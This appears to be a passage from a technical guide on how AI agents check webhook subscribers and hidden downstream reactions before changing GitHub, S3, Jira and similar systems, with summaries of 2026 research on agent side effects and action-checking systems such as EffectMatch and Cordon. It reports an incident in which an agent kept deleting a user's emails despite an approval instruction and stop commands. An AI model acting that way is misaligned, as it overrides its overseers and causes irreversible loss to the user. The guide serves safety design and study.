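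The difference is in the receiver's code and data, which the test doesn't exercise. A receiver may ignore small amounts or skip anything marked as a test. It may also handle a single deletion harmlessly but fail or raise an alarm after 40,000 deletions. In an n8n workflow, a condition may send the dummy file down a branch that does nothing. To learn how the receiver will react, the supervisor has to read its code, ask its owner or run it on a separate copy with realistic records.

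Testing a webhook can also do damage. Besides `ping` requests, GitHub offers a test call that resends the latest push event to a repository's webhook, so a deployment server might deploy that version again. A fine-grained token needs only read access to "Webhooks" for this call, so an agent with read-only access can set off a deployment.

GitHub answers the push test with the same 204 code whether it sent the push or skipped a webhook that isn't subscribed to pushes, so the agent has to check the delivery log to find out which happened. The test also requires the webhook's ID, so the agent can test only webhooks whose IDs it already has.

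## Deciding what to do with the list

An address and a few event names are rarely enough to decide whether a change should go ahead. For each matching subscriber, the agent should also record who owns it, what it will probably do, whether anyone can undo that, and how the agent knows. For the merge into `shop`, after the organization owner has asked around, the record could look like this:

| Subscriber | Owner | Likely action | Can anyone undo it? | How the agent knows |
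|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment server | Platform team | Deploys the new code to customers | Yes, by deploying the old version | It read the server's configuration |
| Team chat | Development team | Posts a message | No, but the message is harmless | The last ten merges did the same |
| Compliance log | Security team | Stores the events | No, by design | The owner confirmed it |
| Automated tests | Outside company | Runs the tests | Nothing to undo | The app's public description |
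| Project planner | Outside company | Marks two tasks as finished and may notify a contractor | Partly | A guess from the app's name |
| Time tracker | Finance team | Stops the clock and bills the client | Only by sending a correction | The owner remembered connecting it |

The last column is more useful than a percentage because an approver can check whether the agent read a configuration file, but not whether it is "80% sure". If the agent is only guessing, it should record the worst plausible action instead of the most likely one.

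Reversing the agent's change doesn't necessarily reverse the reactions to it. If someone reverts the merge, GitHub sends another `push` and the deployment server deploys the older code, which is probably what the team wants. But the client still has the bill, and reopening the issue might start the clock again. A reversal is also a change, so it needs its own list of events.

Subscriber lists the agent couldn't read in full belong in a separate part of the record, with the reason and the name of someone who could read them. Otherwise, a table of six subscribers looks complete even though it may not be. The reason matters because the follow-up depends on whether the request was refused, the list showed only the caller's own subscriptions, or the API had no call for listing subscribers.

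### Six choices

The agent can **proceed** if every likely reaction is wanted or easy to undo, and the subscriber lists it hasn't read probably contain nothing worse. Many merges pass this test, though some teams require a person to approve the deployment that follows.

**Making the change smaller** limits the damage and gives the agent a chance to see what subscribers do. Instead of deleting 40,000 invoices at once, it could delete ten, wait and check. The wait depends on how long the platform retries failed deliveries: up to about 75 minutes for Jira, a day by default for EventBridge and three days for Stripe. A trial is less useful if a single event can do serious harm, such as sending a customer a false cancellation notice.

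**Trying the change on a copy** shows whether the change itself works. The copy should be in a test organization that has no organization-wide webhooks or apps. A copy of `shop` inside the `acme` organization would still have subscribers, because `acme`'s webhooks and some of its apps cover every repository.

Copied systems can also contain real addresses. Pulse Software's *Advisory* describes a weekend of internal security testing when a non-production system sent emails by mistake, and customers may have received several each. The company's live services were unaffected, so checking only those services would have missed the problem.

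**Warning the owners** takes little effort, and they can prepare in ways the agent can't. For example, the owner of a receiver can queue incoming events until someone has checked them. A good warning includes the event names, the expected number of events and the time of the change.

According to Atlassian, if an agent built as a Connect app adds an `X-Atlassian-Webhook-Trace` header to a Jira request, Jira copies the header to every webhook message that the request causes. A subscriber's owner can then tell those messages from ones caused by other people. If the subscriber's reaction would be hard to undo, the agent should not only warn the owner but also wait for the owner to agree before making the change.

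**Pausing a subscription** keeps the receiver from reacting to the agent's change, but it also stops delivery of events caused by other people's work. Pausing an organization webhook on GitHub affects all the organization's repositories. GitHub's *Disabling webhooks* explains that an admin can reactivate a deactivated webhook but can't restore a deleted one. Only the app's owner or its appointed managers can deactivate a GitHub App's webhook. A pause makes sense if the owner agrees, it is short, and the receiver can catch up afterwards.

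**Handing the decision to a person** is the right choice if a serious reaction can't be undone and the agent is guessing about it, or when owners disagree. For example, the platform team may want the merge today while finance wants it after the billing run.

An agent told to ask for approval may not wait for it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records a report by Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, that an agent running on the program OpenClaw tried to delete emails from Yue's inbox despite an instruction to seek approval and repeated commands to stop. Yue said the agent had lost the approval instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space. Yue reportedly had to shut it down on the computer hosting it. It is safer to give the agent credentials that can't make the change until a person has approved it.

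### When an unreadable list should stop the change

If an agent had to stop whenever it couldn't read the list of subscribers, it could do almost no work on some platforms. Nobody can list Google Drive's notification channels, so the agent could never edit a Drive file. In Jira, an agent without administrator rights couldn't correct a typo in an issue.

Asking a person to check every change isn't practical. If an agent makes 200 Jira changes a day and an administrator needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take almost 17 hours. If the administrator checks only deletions and large bulk edits, and there are six of those a day, the checks take half an hour.

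The best argument for allowing the other 194 is that people make the same kinds of changes all day. If a team edits 300 issues daily, a hidden subscriber already receives those events, and one more edit is unlikely to cause anything new. This argument is weaker if the agent's change is unusual in size, type or timing, such as 5,000 edits in an hour or the first project deletion in years. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed earlier harm, but a subscriber might have been sending customer data to a former supplier for months without anyone noticing.

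A more workable rule is for the agent to stop if the unread list could contain a subscriber to these events and a plausible reaction would be serious and hard to undo. For routine changes with a good record, the agent can go ahead and note the gap. If somebody can read the list within an hour, it makes sense to wait even when the risk is moderate. If nobody can read it, as with Drive channels, waiting won't help, so the agent has to reduce the risk some other way or ask a person to accept it.

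An administrator can also approve a type of change instead of approving each change separately. After reading the list of Jira webhooks, the administrator might allow the agent to correct up to 50 titles a day in project PRJ for the next 30 days. The daily limit keeps the number of events close to what subscribers normally receive, and someone has to read the list again when the approval expires.

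### Damage from editing subscriptions

An agent that pauses somebody's webhook or adds its own notification is editing settings other systems depend on. Update calls can also erase settings the agent didn't mean to change.

GitHub's full webhook update call is `PATCH /repos/{owner}/{repo}/hooks/{hook_id}`. If the request includes `events`, GitHub replaces the webhook's whole event list. An agent that sends only `["issues"]` to add issue events to a deployment server's webhook therefore unsubscribes the server from pushes. The `add_events` and `remove_events` fields add or remove individual events and leave the rest of the list unchanged.

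According to GitHub, the same call removes the webhook's secret unless the request includes the old secret or a new one. An agent that reads the configuration to find the old secret gets eight asterisks. If it sends the asterisks back with the other settings, they probably become the new secret. Otterdog, a tool for managing GitHub settings through configuration files, also ends up with asterisks in its file in place of the secret when it imports a webhook.

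An agent that needs to change only the address should use the separate call ending in `/config`. Pausing is harder because the `active` switch exists only in the full call. Read literally, GitHub's warning means that sending just `{"active": false}` would pause the webhook and remove its secret. But GitHub's sample request omits the secret, so the secret may survive if the request leaves out `config` entirely. A supervisor can test this on a dummy webhook or have an admin deselect "Active" on the website.

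A receiver that checks signatures will reject messages after the signing secret changes. This can stop HCP Terraform, a service that sets up servers and other infrastructure from configuration files, from picking up changes to a GitHub repository. HashiCorp's *500 error on the github repo webhook deliveries* traces the problem to someone changing the secret by hand, and advises customers never to do so. Reconnecting the workspace to the repository fixes it.

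A receiver that also accepts unsigned messages would keep working without the secret, so perhaps nobody would notice that anyone who knows its address can now send it fake events.

Changing a GitLab webhook's address resets its secret token, according to GitLab's *Group webhooks API*. In GitLab's *terraform provider should never in place edit webhook*, a user describes a team that changed its webhook addresses with Terraform, a tool that applies settings from files. Terraform's plan showed only the address changing, so an approver reading it would not have seen that the update would also blank the token of every webhook it touched. The team's server then rejected the deliveries with 401 errors, and somebody had to re-enter the secret by hand in each project.

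Jira keeps an admin webhook's secret when an update omits it, and removes it only when the value is empty or `null`. An agent that assumes GitHub does the same would delete the secret there by omitting it.

Writing an Amazon S3 bucket's notification settings replaces the whole configuration, according to AWS's *PutBucketNotificationConfiguration*. Suppose an agent sends a configuration with a single queue so that it gets a message whenever someone adds a file to `acme-records`. S3 removes the Lambda function, the SNS topic and the EventBridge switch from the configuration. The search index, the three SNS subscribers, the compliance log and the customer database all stop receiving the bucket's events. The two EventBridge rules still exist and are enabled, so a person who checks only the rules will think everything works.

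The agent therefore has to read the current configuration, add its entry and send back the complete result. This can still erase a colleague's entry if the colleague adds it between the agent's read and its write. AWS documents no version number or similar check for this request, so neither the agent nor the colleague should expect an error.

The write also makes S3 send a test notification to the SNS and SQS destinations in the request, so the records manager who subscribes to the topic by email would probably get one. If a test message fails, S3 rejects the entire configuration, so one broken old topic can block an unrelated addition. The `x-amz-skip-destination-validation` header skips these checks.

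Several users of deployment tools have accidentally erased S3 notifications. In *S3 event notification stack1 overwrite notification stack2*, Noobcloud described two separately deployed projects that each defined a notification for the same bucket. Deploying the second project overwrote the first one's notification. In Pulumi's *Any known issues with adding S3 bucket notifications*, a user used Pulumi, another deployment tool, to add a notification to a bucket that already had three, and lost those three.

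These two posts are undated, but the API still works the same way. Pulumi's *BucketNotification* (2026) warns that applying its notification resource overwrites any notification configuration already on the bucket. For teams that share a bucket, it recommends sending events to EventBridge, where each team can add its own rule without rewriting anyone else's. If EventBridge delivery is already on, an agent that needs notifications should add its own rule there too.

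### Events missed during a pause

A paused subscriber may never receive the events it missed. GitHub doesn't resend failed deliveries automatically. *Redelivering webhooks* explains that a person with admin access can resend deliveries from the past three days, on the website or through the API. But GitHub doesn't send events to a deactivated webhook, so after a pause there is probably nothing to resend. The agent would have to give the receiver's owner a list of what changed, or the receiver would have to read the repository's current state.

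Reading the current state doesn't recover everything. If a customer's issue was closed and reopened during the pause, the issue looks unchanged, and a compliance log would be missing both events.

GitLab's API lists a group webhook's requests from the past seven days and can resend them one at a time. The default limit is five per minute for each user, shared by all webhooks in the group, so resending 200 requests takes 40 minutes. Requests can't be resent through GitLab's website if the webhook's address has changed. An agent that pauses a subscriber by pointing its webhook somewhere else could lose the secret token and the ability to resend requests through the website.

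Missed events are easier to recover with Stripe because an app can list the account's events separately from their deliveries. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* describes how to request only the event types the receiver needs, starting after the last successful delivery. It also suggests setting `delivery_success` to false, which returns events with pending or failed deliveries. After a deliberate pause, omitting this setting is safer because Stripe may not count an event as failed if it never tried to send it to the paused webhook.

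A pause can affect older events too. The email service Resend stops delivery attempts when a customer disables a webhook, according to its *Retries and replays*. A message that failed an hour before the pause and was awaiting a retry would then need a manual replay.

The person who ends the pause should check that events are arriving again, because a stopped webhook may not trigger an alert. GitLab's *Product webhooks are disabled and need manual intervention to be enabled* reports that, after errors, GitLab disabled webhooks its own staff used to collect data on failed jobs and didn't notify the team. For most receivers, holding events in a queue is safer than pausing the webhook because the platform keeps delivering them.

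### Listing again before the change

A list can go out of date while the agent waits for approval. If a company adds ten subscriptions every 30 days, as in the inventory example, and approval takes two days, the chance that at least one is added during the wait is about 49%. If the agent lists the subscriptions again one minute before the change, the chance of missing a new one falls to about 0.02%.

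The agent should compare the two lists entry by entry, using each subscription's ID. Comparing only the totals would miss a webhook that replaced another. On GitHub, the agent should compare the address, event names, `active` setting and `updated_at` date. S3's configuration has no such date, so the agent has to compare the complete replies, ignoring the order of the entries.

Some lists change even if nobody edits them. Jira's dynamic webhooks and Microsoft Graph's subscriptions expire. GitLab disables a failing webhook for one minute at first, and for up to 24 hours if the failures continue. In March 2025, GitLab announced changes that let more disabled webhooks recover automatically. A webhook listed as disabled may therefore be active again by the time the agent acts.

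If the comparison shows a new matching subscriber, or an existing one whose filter has widened, the approval no longer covers the change and the agent should go back to the approver. If a subscriber that the record depended on has disappeared, such as the compliance log before a large deletion, the agent should find out why. A new subscriber that doesn't match the events needs no action.

If only an administrator can read a list, an administrator has to repeat the query by hand, so it helps to schedule the change for when one is available. Checking the lists again won't show whether a receiver's code has changed, so the owner of an important subscriber should confirm that it still behaves as it did at the first check.

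### A report for the approver

An approver needs a much shorter document than the full record. Suppose an agent plans to rename `acme/shop`, which also hosts an action that other repositories use. An organization owner has supplied the organization's lists, and the agent has searched the organization for the old name. Its report could read:

> The proposed change is to rename `acme/shop` to `acme/storefront` on Tuesday at 10:00, and we can rename it back. The rename will send a `repository` (`renamed`) event to the security team's compliance log, which will store it permanently. The log's owner confirmed that this is harmless. Deployments would stop until the platform team edits one setting, because its deployment server's configuration accepts pushes only from `acme/shop`. Two workflows that use an action in `shop` would also fail until their owners update the name. I searched only `acme`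 for these workflows, and I couldn't list enterprise webhooks or webhooks created by OAuth apps. I recommend waiting until the platform team and workflow owners have prepared their updates and an enterprise owner has checked for `repository` webhooks. I will then list the subscribers again before renaming.

The deployment server isn't subscribed to `repository` events, so an agent that looked only for matching subscribers would have left it off the list. The rename would seem to go well until the next merge, when the server would ignore the push.

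The unread list of enterprise webhooks matters more for the rename than it did for the merge, because enterprise webhooks can subscribe to `repository` events. For example, an enterprise-wide system might create a new backup for every renamed repository and delete the old one.

If no enterprise owner has answered by Tuesday, the approver could still allow the rename once the other updates are ready. That would be reasonable if the company has renamed other repositories this year without trouble, but harder to justify if this is the first rename since someone installed a new backup system.

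## What experiments show about agents and hidden reactions

Checking for subscribers is worth the effort only if agents make better changes when they know what those changes will trigger. Experiments published in 2026 support part of this idea, but most concern automatic rules inside one system, not webhooks that notify outside systems.

### Agents that saw only "success"

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. The agents couldn't see the test system's more than 4,000 business rules, which change the database immediately, or its 55 active workflows, which run longer processes.

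The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 67 of them, a model predicts which database fields an action will change, and in another 67 it infers the action from the changes. In 50 tasks, it looks for a broken constraint in a finished series of actions. In the remaining 50, called agentic tasks, the agent does the work itself.

In one example, an agent assigns equipment, and nobody may receive an asset that requires a higher clearance level than their own. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that User X has three assets and level 3 clearance, and the agent has to assign assets D and E, which both require level 3.

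1. The agent assigns D, and ServiceNow reports success.
2. X now has more than three assets, so a workflow lowers X's clearance to level 2.
3. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which takes away every asset that requires more than level 2, including D.
4. The agent assigns E, which breaks the constraint because X no longer has the clearance for it.

The replies to the agent's two calls reveal none of this, just as GitHub's reply to a merge doesn't mention the deployment that follows.

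Gupta and colleagues ran the agentic tasks in two ways. In one, agents saw only the replies from their tools. In the other, they also saw a log of every database change after each action, apart from some system tables that the researchers removed. A clean success means that the agent reached the goal without breaking a constraint. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks out of 50, the results were:

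| Model | Clean successes, replies only | Clean successes, with logs | Goal reached but constraint broken, replies only | Goal reached but constraint broken, with logs | Cost per task, replies only | Cost per task, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 15 | 14 | 14 | $1.79 | $3.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 9 | $0.14 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 8 | 16 | 13 | $0.41 | $0.64 |
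| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | $3.08 | $5.00 |

The logs raised Sonnet 4.5's clean success rate from 4% to 30% and GPT-5.1's from 2% to 14%. They also made each task two to three times as expensive for these two models, but lowered the cost per clean success. If the per-task cost is an average over all 50 tasks, Sonnet 4.5's cost per clean success fell from about $45 to $12.

Agents reached the goal while breaking a constraint about as often with logs (47 of 200 attempts across the four models) as without them (49 of 200). With logs, agents finished more tasks without breaking a constraint, but even with full logs, agents that reported success had often broken one. According to Gupta and colleagues, agents generally didn't try to reverse a violation. Some tasks were impossible under the constraints, and the instructions told agents to report these, but no model recognized them.

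The amount of information may be part of the problem. One sample action in the benchmark produced 88 logged changes across four tables. In the tasks where models looked for broken constraints, the material averaged 53,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for one violation and 109,000 for several combined. Models were much less accurate on the longer tasks. An agent with a list of 40 subscribers might have similar trouble finding the one that matters.

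With only 50 tasks, these percentages are rough. The 95% confidence intervals for Sonnet 4.5, calculated as if the tasks were independent, are 1% to 13% without logs and 19% to 44% with them. For GPT-5.1, they are from under 1% to 10% without logs and 7% to 26% with them, so the two ranges overlap. The tasks aren't independent, because the researchers made them from 10 templates with five variants each. GPT-5.1's seven clean successes could all come from two templates, and Sonnet 4.5's 15 from three. The improvement for Sonnet 4.5 is probably real, but its size could be quite different on other tasks.

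The experiment also differs from a subscriber check in two ways. The reactions came from ServiceNow's own rules, so one database log could capture them, but no such log exists for a deployment server or a customer's billing system. The agents saw each effect only after causing it, so they could adjust their next step but couldn't avoid the first reaction. Their instructions also told them to follow the steps in order, which left little room to plan around a problem.

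### Predicting effects from the rules

The models in that experiment date from late 2025. Researchers have since repeated the prediction tasks with newer models, but apparently not the 50 agentic tasks.

Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, came closest to testing the effect of information given before a change. They asked models to predict the effects of an action on ServiceNow, giving them the relevant business rules in the prompt, a tool for looking up the rules, or neither. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of correctly predicted changes by the number of changes that happened, were predicted, or both. If ten fields change and a model predicts six changes, four of them correctly, it scores 4 / 12 = 33%.

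| Model | No rules | Rules looked up | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |

Looking up the rules gave each model roughly 70% of the benefit of having them in the prompt. This is good evidence that a model can use information about reactions before they happen. But if access controls hide the rules, the agent must guess.

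The scores remain low even when models can see every relevant rule. In two cases examined closely, models caught 75% to 85% of the changes from the first two rules in a chain, but only 4% to 11% of those from rules that ran much later. In the GitHub example, an agent might therefore predict the deployment but miss the release dashboard that reacts to it.

A plain list of subscribers would probably help less than these rules did, because a business rule states which field will change and how.

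In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), agents worked out 25 hidden ServiceNow rules by changing records and reading rule definitions, and saved notes on what they learned. The researchers then changed one rule, added another and removed a third. On average, agents that used their saved notes predicted effects better than agents that looked up the rules for every question (81.8% against 74.0% on the same kind of score).

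All three models detected the changed rule and the new one, but none dropped the rule that was no longer active. That rule had recalculated an item's total whenever someone edited the quantity or unit cost. Each model edited those fields, got no new total, and read a list of active rules that no longer included the recalculation rule. One model read such lists 35 times and still kept the rule in its notes.

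An agent with an old subscriber list could make the same mistake, so it is safer to have ordinary code compare the old and new lists.

### Comparing the result with the approval

Another approach is to check what a change did before making it permanent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, EffectMatch, in *Beyond Approved Actions*. In their main example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, which is code that runs automatically when a record changes, also adds a notification nobody approved.

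EffectMatch makes the change inside a database transaction, which it can still cancel. It records every write, including the trigger's, and compares the result with the approved one:

- If it has observed everything and the two match, it makes the change permanent.
- If they differ, it cancels both writes. Here the invoice stays "pending" and the notification disappears.
- If it can't establish that it has observed everything, it treats the result as uncertain and blocks the steps that depend on it.

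The largest test used 206 shopping, customer support and travel tasks. The researchers ran each task three times normally, three times with a write left out and three times with a write duplicated, for 618 runs of each kind. They compared EffectMatch against saving every result and against a simpler safeguard that discards the work if any tool returns an error.

| Runs | Save everything | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
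|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: correct results saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Write left out: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Write duplicated: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

These results are less impressive than they look because, for the 206 tasks, the researchers gave EffectMatch the approved result from an earlier correct run. In ordinary use, someone has to write down the expected result in advance. The researchers did this for 12 of the business tasks, using the request, the starting data and the business rules, and EffectMatch again rejected every wrong result.

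An omitted or duplicated write is also different from a hidden reaction. The test closer to one used three database tasks in which a trigger added an extra write. In nine runs, a checker that read only the submitted command let all nine unwanted writes through, and EffectMatch let none through.

EffectMatch could do this because the trigger was inside the boundary it controlled. Before starting, it checks every route by which the command could cause a lasting change, and it does not run the command if it can neither observe nor block one of them. A subscriber that polls isn't on any of those routes. Suppose a warehouse system reads the order database every minute and ships whatever is marked "paid". The agent marks an order as paid, the result matches the approval, and EffectMatch saves it. The warehouse then sends the parcel, which EffectMatch did not include in its comparison.

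On outside services, EffectMatch often can't hold a change for inspection. In a test on GitHub, it read an issue back after editing it and compared the title, text, status, labels and assignees. It detected all 40 cases in which someone had altered the title separately, but by then the changes were already live. If closing the issue had made a time tracker bill a client, the bill wouldn't have appeared in any of those five fields.

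### Two situations that look the same

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason why better judgment can't make up for a missing subscriber. Let H be the history of everything that happens during a task, and let π(H) be the part a check can observe. If π(H) = π(H′) for a harmful history H and a harmless history H′, the check can't reliably decide which to allow.

If two GitHub organizations are identical except that one has the hidden time tracker, an owner's token gets the same webhook list from both. An agent that decides from that list has to treat them alike. It will either merge in both, which bills a client in one, or wait in both, which delays a harmless merge in the other. A more capable model might choose the better policy, but it can't tell the organizations apart without new evidence, such as an audit log entry or an answer from the finance team.

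Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with 38 pairs of tasks. In each pair, only one task had a hidden harmful effect, but the information available beforehand was identical. A reviewer that approves x of the harmless tasks also approves their x harmful counterparts, so it can stop at most 38 − x harmful tasks and get at most 38 of the 76 decisions right, or half. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 harmless tasks and stopped 30 harmful ones, which is exactly that limit. A check with access to the results afterwards got all 76 right.

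Cordon can check more of what an agent does because it makes the agent's file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In one case, a helper command that looked routine also wrote to a file controlling remote logins. Cordon ran the command on the copy, detected the extra write and discarded it. It stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows that Chen and colleagues built, while versions of existing defenses did so in 14.

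Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this only works for effects that pass through Cordon and that it can observe. For example, Cordon could hold an agent's request to merge a pull request, but once it releases the request, GitHub notifies subscribers from its own servers, and Cordon can't observe or stop those messages.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given agents a list of outside subscribers before a change or measured whether they look for one unprompted, though several experiments have tested something similar.

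*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models could see the full starting data, including who was on each invitation. In one task, the user asked to move a meeting that included outside partners, and the agent wasn't supposed to send them new invitations. On tasks of this kind, models made an unauthorized change in 6.5% of runs (about 38 of 583), so seeing the recipients doesn't prevent every mistake. But the researchers didn't run the same tasks with the recipients hidden, so the result doesn't show how much seeing them helped.

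In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had small coding models list which other programs a code change might break, then choose which ones to update first. They told the models to make the list, so this doesn't show whether agents would do it on their own. Training on the results of earlier changes helped the models find dependencies missing from the recorded map of the software, although the map was better for finding the dependencies it contained.

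Their decision rule would also suit a list of possible subscribers. Let p be the probability that a change breaks a program. If preparing the program takes a hours of work and repairing the damage takes d hours, preparing it is worthwhile when p > a / d. For example, if warning a subscriber's owner and waiting for an answer takes four hours of work and repairing the damage would take 40, the agent should warn the owner when the chance of damage is above 10%. A quick check that settles whether the change would break the subscriber can save time. If reading the subscriber's settings takes half an hour and the chance of damage is 30%, checking first takes 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 hours on average, compared with four hours for warning the owner straight away.

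*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) varied how much a customer lookup revealed. When the lookup hid a second matching customer or gave only the number of matches, many agents edited the record they could see, which was sometimes the wrong person's. Showing every match reduced this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) counted how often agents checked their status after a task's owner changed. In 12 of one model's 15 unauthorized completions, the agent had sent its change along with the preparatory steps, before a warning could reach it. A test of subscriber checks should therefore record whether the agent looked for subscribers before its first change.

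Such a test could use a copy of a code host or issue tracker with working webhooks and simulated receivers. Each task would have two versions that differ only in what one subscriber does. In the harmless version it posts a message, and in the harmful one it bills a client. Agents would do the tasks under six conditions:

| What the agent gets | What the condition would show |
|---|---|
| No list and no way to get one | How often harmful reactions happen by default |
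| A tool that lists subscribers, which the task doesn't mention | Whether agents look unprompted |
| The same tool and an instruction to check | Whether agents use it properly when told to |
| A list of addresses and event names | Whether the bare list helps |
| The same list with each subscriber's likely action | Whether knowing the reaction helps more |
| A list without the harmful subscriber, and a note that one source refused access | Whether agents take a known gap seriously |

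The researchers would record how often agents caused the harmful reaction and how often they finished the harmless version of the task. Without the second figure, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. Agents would also need safe alternatives, such as making a smaller change or asking the subscriber's owner. Some receivers should behave differently depending on an event's contents, like many of the n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues studied.

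The test would need more tasks than *World of Workflows* had. If a list reduced harmful reactions from 50% of tasks to 30%, researchers would need about 93 independent tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they wrote five variants of each task, and results for variants of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, they would need 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many, or about 280 tasks from 56 templates per condition. Comparing the same tasks across conditions could reduce that number.
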